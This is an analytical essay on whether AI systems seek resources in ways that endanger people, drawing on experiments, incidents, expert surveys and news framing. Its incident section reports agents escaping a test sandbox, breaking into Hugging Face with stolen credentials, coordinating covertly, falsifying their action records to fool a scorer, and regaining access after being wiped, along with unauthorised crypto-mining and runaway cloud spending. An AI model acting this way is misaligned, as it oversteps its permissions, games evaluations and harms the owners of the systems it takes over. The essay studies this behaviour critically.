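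The worlds in these experiments are small and the tasks short. The agents in Azarm and colleagues' test had at most 25 turns per job, which leaves little time for extra resources to become useful, and none of them could have overpowered the people running the test. Bostrom expected an AI to cooperate for as long as it needed people, so all the low rates reported here are compatible with his view. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking in existing systems, and suggests that those systems probably weren't sophisticated enough yet. That may be right, but someone who explains every reassuring result this way can't also treat alarming results from the same systems as confirmation.

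### Results that would count

A fair test of resource-seeking would give an agent an open-ended task, such as improving a weather forecast that gets slightly better with every extra computer. The agent would be able to take computing power that other people visibly depended on. Nobody would threaten to switch the agent off, and its instructions would not suggest taking anything.

Experiments would support the resource argument if agents given many different tasks, such as making a forecast, kept taking computers long after their work was good enough, even as they could see other people's services failing. The evidence would be stronger if the agents stopped when extra computers no longer helped, and if more capable models took more computers.

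The argument would be weaker if agents that clearly knew how to take the computers settled for what they had or asked for more, and if they kept doing so as models became more capable, the computers became easier to take, and the signs of a test disappeared. An agent that left other people's computers alone but disabled its own off switch would be evidence for threat removal.

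## Incidents in which AI agents took resources

AI agents have also taken computing power and data from real owners when no researcher had written a scenario to tempt them. These cases avoid the problem that a model may be acting out a familiar story. But people notice incidents because something went wrong, and hardly anyone counts the agents that had the same opportunity and ignored it. Incidents can therefore show that a kind of behaviour occurs, but they are weak evidence of how often.

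### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models to write software and operate computers. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in a computing environment that was supposed to be closed off. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by running calculations.

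The developers concluded that the agent had used graphics processors (GPUs) meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either of these things, and its tasks didn't require them. The developers had first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the firewall violations kept recurring in different training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

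The paper doesn't claim that the agent mined cryptocurrency to get more computing power for its tasks, and that explanation fits the mining poorly. Mining uses up computing power to produce money, and the agent took GPUs it already had away from the process that was improving it. To gain anything for its task, it would have needed control of the account that received the coins, and time to spend them on more computers before the task ended. The developers describe neither. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, wanted money that it could spend on books and tutors.

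*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools while under reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two ideas that are usually separate, and the evidence fits "side effect" better. If mining had raised the agent's scores, training should have made it more common, but the violations came and went with no clear pattern. The agent may have been trying things more or less at random. It may also have been reproducing something from its training data, because criminals often use hijacked servers for mining and people have written a great deal about it.

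There is some doubt about whether the agent chose to mine. It could have installed a hidden mining program along with other software from outside, and the timestamps would match in that case too. The developers write that the agent started the relevant steps "proactively", which counts against an accident. But they include no extracts from the logs, and they don't say how many GPUs were involved, for how long, or where the money went. They had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing. Still, a reader can't tell from their account whether the agent wrote a mining program or only ran one.

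The developers responded by creating training tasks that tempted agents to act unsafely, such as a coding job that was easier to finish by altering protected system files. They also created examples of agents doing the job safely. LeCun had this kind of repair in mind when he said that engineers could correct an objective as problems appeared. The developers could attempt it because the firewall had caught the traffic.

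### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test asks an agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. A large group of agents instead escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

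The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

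Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. This resembles the laboratory finding that agents take forbidden shortcuts mostly when the official route is blocked. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if OpenAI had allowed them to work for longer.

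According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The investigators had AI tools label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning as they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one label, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely. By these labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The difference matters little for the resource argument, because on both accounts the agents took things to get a better score.

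The 66 agents with broader interests are more relevant to Bostrom and Omohundro's argument. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful, which is roughly what the two would have expected. However, the agents were also reading one another's messages, and 25 of the 100 were acting partly on assignments from other agents. If 700 agents join the same project, that is much weaker evidence than if each had independently decided to start one.

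The agents mostly took access and information, including passwords and private data, but they also used other people's computers and accounts without permission. They took over a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to reach the internet and prepare the attack. They could already reach the internet by another route, but used this machine because it was more convenient. They also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines.

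Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the data that the test asked for. They didn't submit it because they believed the scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had obtained it in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without accessing Hugging Face. An agent can therefore do damage by taking something it wrongly believes will help it achieve its goal. Arguments about instrumental convergence usually concern what would actually help an agent, which may be a poor guide to what an agent with mistaken beliefs will do.

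OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions in the attack a byproduct of trying to solve the test, while its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI wanted the agents to demonstrate a skill, and the agents pursued the score that was supposed to measure it.

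### Scruples, sacrifice and an outage

Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. One agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another called the attack malicious and did not take part.

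Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but such scruples very rarely changed what they did. Unlike GPT-4o in its conversation with Thorstad, these agents thought they had something to gain by doing wrong, so their case is a better test of moral motivation. Most of them failed it by going ahead with the attack. But breaking into a company's servers is a far smaller wrong than mass murder, and METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

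The agents showed little sign of the survival drive Omohundro described. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, hoping the results would help the others. One with a large budget left appears to have agreed to finish early because it thought its chance of passing was already close to zero. Omohundro would expect an agent to stop protecting itself once survival no longer served its goal, but he gives less reason to expect it to help hundreds of others achieve their goals. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which working with other agents had brought better results.

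Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In every case that METR saw, their reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer and not about people, though the falsification might look like an attempt to escape human control.

The clearest harm from a side effect came before the break-in, when agents in earlier runs used an internal OpenAI service for distributing software so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July and OpenAI had to replace it. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents were trying to cause the outage, which didn't help them. They made a shared resource unusable for everyone else, as the solar-panel machine does with farmland, though here the loss only inconvenienced some engineers.

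OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had pried into systems outside their task increasingly often as the run went on, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. Alparslan and colleagues had seen the opposite trend late in a small model's training, but that model had no infrastructure to pry into. OpenAI also reports, from its own experiments after the event, that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test.

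The evidence here is much better than in ROME's case, because outside investigators examined the agents' reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and had the right to remove confidential material, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

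### A cloud bill of $6,531.30

In a third, smaller case, somebody set an AI agent to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent rented machines from Amazon's cloud service for the scan. The operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30, or about $270 an hour if all the charges came from that day.

The details come from a blog post, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, written from the network's side rather than the operator's. The post contains only inferences about what the operator intended, so it is better evidence of how the agent behaved than of what the agent was asked to do. Members of the network seem to have deliberately misled the agent and wasted its paid traffic. If so, the agent wasn't solely responsible for the size of the bill.

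The rented machines had an obvious use in the task, unlike ROME's mining, and the agent didn't need to break in anywhere to get them. InfoQ (2026) traces the incident to a single credential that put no restriction on what the agent could rent. The operator had given the agent this access, so it's hard to call the rentals theft. InfoQ adds that cloud companies record the rental of a new machine within minutes, while the cost shows up in billing data about a day later. A warning based on spending would therefore have reached this operator at around the time the agent was shut down anyway.

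The task could use almost any amount of computing. DN42 draws its newer addresses from a block of 2^120 possibilities. At a billion addresses a second, checking every one would take about 4 × 10^19 years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. The agent apparently scanned only part of the block. But the user, without thinking about open-ended goals, had given it a job that more machines could always advance, and the spending stopped only when a person intervened.

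### How near these cases come to the feared one

| Incident | What the agents took | Did it serve the assigned goal? | Permission | Sign of hostility | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPU time meant for training | Not in any evident way | None | None reported | Its developers |
| Hugging Face | Credentials, private data and the use of other people's computers | The agents thought it would help their scores, but it wasn't needed | None, and many agents knew it | None found | OpenAI, and METR and Redwood using OpenAI's records |
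| DN42 | About $6,500 of cloud computing | Yes, at least in part | Access with no spending limit | None evident | A blog post from the network's side; InfoQ on the credential |

Only the break-in at Hugging Face clearly shows agents taking what belonged to others because they expected it to help with a goal. It is strong evidence that agents can do this without malice, and that knowing they shouldn't may not stop them. The agents also got past the defences of two technology companies, which gives some support to the claim that a capable AI could take resources from people who object.

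Nobody in these incidents lost food, land, or energy that they needed to live. The owners could revoke the passwords, rebuild the machines and, in the DN42 case, pay the bill. The agents also put up little resistance when they lost what they had taken, whereas the most dangerous systems Carlsmith describes would fight to keep their access. When Hugging Face locked agents out on 13 July, some of those still running decided to wait, and one told the others that its stolen password no longer worked.

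However, the behaviour outlasted any single agent. OpenAI wiped an earlier set of the agents' messages on 6 July, but new agents were exchanging messages again two days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of an internal system. This could happen without any agent wanting to survive, because OpenAI kept giving similar problems to similar agents, which kept finding similar solutions.

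People were also slower to notice and correct the problem than we would expect from Carlsmith's argument. OpenAI received an alert about its agents' activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Once it understood what was happening, it stopped the test and began removing the agents' access within hours. An AI taking something people couldn't replace might have done serious harm in those three weeks.

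One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. That seems a fair description of the agents' skill and willingness to ignore limits. The incident is less clearly a warning about insatiable demand for resources, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, which is a goal that can be completed. The DN42 agent had a task that no number of machines could complete, but it was far less able to take machines from anyone. None of the three cases combined a task that could never be completed with a strong ability to take resources.

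## What surveys of AI researchers show

Many AI experts are unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", which names the idea behind the resource argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how familiar they were with it. It was known well or fairly well by 21%, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but the results table implies at least 37%.

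In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 40% of the sample (77 plus 63, minus 100) agreed with this while knowing little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Some of them may have known the idea without the label, since 51% of all respondents expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge spontaneously in advanced AI. Experts also normally don't know every specialist term, and 43% knew as little about empirical risk minimisation, the standard theory of training a system by reducing its average error on examples.

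Neither question was about resources. Field's definition of instrumental convergence uses self-preservation as its example, and none of the nine statements respondents rated mentions an AI acquiring energy, land or computers. The answers are therefore better evidence of whether respondents believe an AI would have a motive to remove threats than of whether they believe the resource argument.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

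Field based the nine statements on objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then checked which answers went together and found two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field calls this cluster "AI as controllable tool". In the other cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

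The two clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve attention. But someone who expects AI to remain a tool, as 37% did, will probably reject the resource argument before considering whether an AI could take people's farmland.

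Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. About 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship.

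Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were slightly less sceptical about AI risk. The correlation between familiarity with the term and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% (only about seven people) expected AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

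Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried may read more about AI safety, and the ten or so safety researchers could account for much of the correlation. Field also had respondents read a short passage and rate the statements again, and their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that people are sceptical because nobody has explained the arguments to them, since longer study might have more effect than five minutes of reading.

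Respondents rated a passage from Stuart Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* the most convincing of the four, ahead of a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the ranking is only weak evidence that researchers find Russell's reasoning persuasive.

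### What an optimiser does with the things its goal leaves out

Russell's essay explains how an AI could do great harm through neglect. An optimiser is a program that looks for the settings that give the best score. Russell argues that if the score depends on only some of the things an optimiser can change, the optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those.

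Suppose a machine controls 100 fields, each of which can hold solar panels or wheat, and its score is the number of fields with panels. The best plan has no wheat because wheat takes up land that could hold panels, even though the score doesn't penalize wheat itself. The machine would have no reason to change something that didn't affect the score even indirectly, such as the colour of the farm gates, so Russell's "often" is an important qualification.

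Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem showed that a little concern for wheat might not change this. But suppose the first fields of wheat matter much more than later ones, so that the score with *w* fields is (100 − *w*) + 5 × ln(*w*). This is highest when *w* is 5, so the machine leaves five fields of wheat, which might not feed everyone who depended on the original farmland.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI Impacts showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument and asked whether the argument pointed at "an important problem".

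This question comes closest of any in these surveys to measuring belief in side-effect harm, because Russell's argument about left-out variables doesn't require the AI to hate people or anyone to threaten it. But a researcher could call the problem important without expecting anyone to starve, since the same argument applies to a news feed that maximises clicks and ignores accuracy. The resource argument also requires that an AI could take resources from people who object, which the question doesn't cover.

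The 2016 survey also covered a related idea, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can improve AI make progress dramatically faster. Half of respondents put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 40% or less, and 29% put it above 60%. Such an explosion would make it easier for one AI to pull far ahead of all others, as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments require. A researcher could therefore accept Russell's point about neglected variables and still doubt that any AI could take over the world's fields. These answers are ten years old, and AI has changed enormously since.

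### Probabilities of extinction without a mechanism

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those in the earlier rounds. The most quoted results are the probabilities that researchers give to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of participants in each round.

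| Year of survey | Respondents | Median probability of an outcome such as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

The 2016 and 2022 figures come from a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of very advanced AI would be, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad result. The later figures come from a direct question about AI advances causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Only some respondents answered the direct question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their number in 2023 as 1,321.

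AI Impacts collected responses to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, objected that it emphasised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. That is a good reason to ask the question, but van Erven's objection matters here because someone who answers 10% might be thinking of starvation, a robot war or an engineered virus. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers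 think about AI in 2022?* includes a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. That question excludes deliberate misuse by people who remain in control, but it still doesn't distinguish between resource acquisition, threat removal and hostility.

The respondents also may not be representative of AI researchers. AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. If no non-respondents would have given extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance, the true share is about 5%, not 51%. That assumption is extreme, but the replies alone can't rule it out. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made a milder version of this point about the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, arguing that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened it.

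The surveys could also be biased in other directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

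Answers to the extinction question depend a lot on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave the audience an adapted version beforehand, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but the organisers had also added a condition that AI development went unimpeded, so the difference isn't purely due to selection.

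Question wording seems to affect researchers' answers about extinction less than their answers on some other topics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions about extinction produced similar answers. By contrast, researchers in the 2024 survey thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't expect an even chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why these dates are so far apart.

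### Which dangers worry researchers most

AI Impacts also asks researchers how much concern particular scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio gives these results from the 2024 survey:

| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
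| Authoritarian governments use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The resource argument fits best under badly set goals, but that row also covers an AI that blackmails people to avoid being replaced and one that keeps everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. So we can't read the 46% as the share of researchers who worry about an AI taking what people need to live.

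The scenarios about information rank highest partly because they are already happening. People can reasonably be more concerned about a near-certain moderate harm than about an unlikely catastrophe, so the ranking doesn't show which danger respondents think would kill the most people. AI Impacts reported that at least a third of respondents in 2023 thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, so few of them can have been worried about only one.

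Few AI researchers name existential risk when they have to state their main concern themselves. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% gave it as their primary concern. The sample and method were different, and someone can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about something else from day to day. A few respondents to Field's open questions rejected the robot-uprising story. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies", and another named the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society. Field selected these answers for publication, so they don't show how common such views are.

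Leading researchers who worry about very advanced AI don't necessarily have the resource argument in mind either. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the concerns they raised most often were the concentration of power and AI-assisted progress made in secret. Both are mainly about what people might do with AI.

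*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts who rated risks over several rounds and saw summaries of one another's reasons. One category was AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals or values. A summary of the comments on it mentions sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and one expert's warning that even misalignment short of a catastrophe could cost billions. Because the category is defined by conflicting goals, it includes both AI that seeks resources such as farmland and AI that seeks revenge.

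Support for work on AI safety is even weaker evidence of belief in the resource argument. In a 2016 survey, 47% of AI researchers wanted safety to have higher priority, as did 68% in a similar survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research. The 2021 paper defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could want all of that because self-driving cars sometimes misread road signs, without accepting the resource argument.

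Researchers are more divided about slowing down. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster, 34% if it progressed more slowly and 29% if it kept its current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers may have become more worried since 2024, unless the two samples differ greatly, but a wish to slow down doesn't show what they are worried about.

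### When safety researchers compared routes to catastrophe

An older survey did cover different routes to catastrophe. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 researchers invited from leading AI safety and governance organisations answered an online questionnaire, and its organisers published a summary in 2021. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause.

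In the first scenario, a single AI quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. In the second, developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and humanity loses control to them. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people actually care about. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

No scenario was a clear favourite. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and it was 20% for "other scenarios". The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three, in which AI systems pursue unwanted goals. So even among people who worked on AI safety and governance, the typical respondent thought a catastrophe was about as likely to come from war, misuse or something else as from those three.

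Respondents disagreed strongly, which these medians don't show. Every scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each. Since starting work in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the first scenario. They may have come to doubt that one AI would pull so far ahead, or may have decided that another kind of catastrophe would happen first.

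In the questionnaire, the AI in the first scenario had goals "hostile to humanity", but the scenario came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the danger doesn't depend on the AI hating people. A respondent could therefore have chosen this scenario while expecting the AI to harm people as a side effect, to remove them as a threat, or to act out of hostility.

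## How the news, fiction and the public describe the danger

Stories about hostile machines are much older than the resource argument. The Week's *AI*, an overview of worst-case fears, traces them to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a company manufactures artificial workers who revolt and kill every human but one. Their leader, Radius, wants to rule others instead of serving a master. This is a hostility scenario, because the robots want power over people for its own sake.

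*The Terminator* (1984) is a less clear case of hostility than its reputation suggests. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a military computer network, came to see all people as a threat. According to the 1991 sequel, Skynet became self-aware, and its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. It then launched nuclear missiles at Russia because it knew that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies in the United States. Skynet attacks to remove a threat, which is also why Russell's coffee robot presses its button.

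*The Matrix* (1999) comes closer to the resource argument, since its machines keep people in pods as a source of electricity. The pods would produce no net energy, because people need at least as much energy in food as their bodies give off. But the machines in the film need people alive, whereas in the resource argument people die because the machine has no use for them, or only for their atoms.

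*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, draws on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction to identify four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity, and hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another. They also hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them. This last fear, which Cave and Dihal call "uprising", covers both Čapek's robots and Skynet. Famine caused by an indifferent machine doesn't clearly fit any of the four fears, except perhaps as an extreme form of redundancy.

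### What the public has in mind

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then presented eight of these stories, four hopeful and four fearful, to a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK. They reported in *"Scary Robots"* (2019) that only two of the eight, about easier lives and longer lives, excited people more than they worried them. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The researchers chose the stories, so the answers show how people feel about an uprising, but an open question would be needed to learn whether they would have thought of revenge, a fight over the off switch or a shortage of food on their own.

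Studies of news coverage have a similar limit, because a worry about losing control of AI could involve any of the three motives. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of New York Times articles in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and found that discussion of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about losing control of it had grown in recent years.

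Readers' letters are closer to answers to an open question, though only the keenest readers write them. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a reposted newspaper Q&A, one reader asked how AI would "actually kill me", guessed at nuclear war, a breakdown of society or a virus, and found the whole idea too vague to take seriously. Another asked how the machines would maintain their power supply once everyone was dead. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*, an online event on the same subject drew more questions than could be answered in half an hour. Some of the public seem to have heard that AI might kill everyone, but not why it would.

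### A resignation in September 2026

Many people heard the warning on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future systems, agreed publicly and put the chance at more than 10% over the next ten years. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon also expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". This phrase leaves out what the AI would want the resources for and how people would die.

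Some of the coverage got the forecasts wrong. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Coxon's deadline and Hubinger's probability into a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone before the 2030 World Cup. The columnist joked about robots "lasering us to death" and interviewed the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who said that predictions are guesses and that people's wishes influence them.

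Other journalists tried to explain how AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described a fear of "rogue" superintelligence and said that experts generally worry about two broad paths. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a republished Wall Street Journal explainer, also sorted most worries into two groups, loss of control and people using AI as a weapon. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* treated the idea that AI would need malice as the biggest misconception about the danger.

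Grace Huckins, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, made the same point in answers that Halk TV translated into Turkish in *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?* Huckins said the most common hypothesis about why an AI would decide to kill us is that we are an obstacle to the goals we gave it, not that it hates us. Business Today summarised the magazine's analysis for Indian readers and added that such a system might try to stop people from switching it off.

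Several columnists have asked chatbots about the danger. When a writer for Cyprus Mail (2026) asked ChatGPT, it first set aside "the science-fiction version" and then described an AI that finds its objective easier to reach if humans stop interfering. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Neil Steinberg of the Chicago Sun-Times writes that Gemini began by saying the scenarios generally don't look like *The Terminator*. He admitted that he had pictured exactly that, with a jealous video doorbell calling in a nuclear strike on the camera across the street. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer for The American Conservative also asked an AI and came away with a comparison of humanity to an anthill on a building site.

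A Daily Mail article, retold in the Romanian report *Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă omenirea?*, opens with the older fear that computers will soon see human beings as enemies to destroy, but then tells a different story. An AI that runs a data centre has to keep its customers' data safe and its services running, and a software fault brings these two aims into conflict. The AI decides that outside help would slow its repairs, so it temporarily locks people out, though it has no enemies at that point. As with Skynet, the trouble starts when a machine prevents interference.

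The table compares seven of these pieces. One of them, CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, is a commentary by Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, republished from The Conversation. The sample is illustrative and can't show how common each explanation is in the news. The table covers only the main passages on why AI might kill people, so a reason marked with a dash may still appear elsewhere in the article.

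| Piece | Hostility | Threat removal | Side-effect harm | Human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times | Not the usual worry, though one scenario has a "malevolent" AI | Yes: AI avoids shutdown | Yes: paperclips | Yes: engineered viruses |
| CNA | Not needed | — | Yes: paperclips | Partly: AI helps society to break down |
| Cyprus Mail | Not needed | Yes: humans interfere with the goal | Partly: the goal leaves human interests out | Yes: weapons and fraud |
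| Business Today | Not needed | Yes: AI prevents shutdown | — | Yes: pathogens |
| The American Conservative | Not needed | — | Yes: the anthill | — |
| Steinberg | His own first thought; the chatbot corrects it | Yes: AI stops people from intervening | Yes: energy, raw materials and human bodies | — |
| *Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă omenirea?* | Yes: humans as enemies | Yes: AI locks people out | — | Mentioned in a quotation |

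In six of the seven rows, the writer or the chatbot says that AI wouldn't need to hate anyone. Threat removal and side-effect harm each appear in five, if the partial case counts. The rows aren't independent, because three are based on chatbots' answers, and the Daily Mail's writer also consulted chatbots. Chatbots learn from existing text, which includes two decades of writing about AI risk, so they are likely to repeat its standard explanations. Their answers are better evidence of what that writing contains than of what journalists would have concluded on their own.

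### "It's not personal"

Writers who want an alternative to *The Terminator* often use the paperclip example, which Bostrom first used in 2003. The Wall Street Journal's explainer says that worried researchers don't usually expect robots to set out to exterminate people, and describes a machine that turns all matter on Earth, including humans, into paperclips. Walsh says of his version that "it's not personal". His AI doesn't hate humanity but recognises that our atoms would be more useful as paperclips.

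The paperclip maximiser is a good example of danger without hostility, because an AI that wants paperclips has no obvious grievance against people. It is less good at separating the two instrumental reasons such an AI might harm them, which are to acquire resources and to prevent interference. In the version Gemini gave Steinberg, the AI preserves itself, takes control of energy and raw materials, and prevents anyone from stopping it. A reader could conclude that these are one motive.

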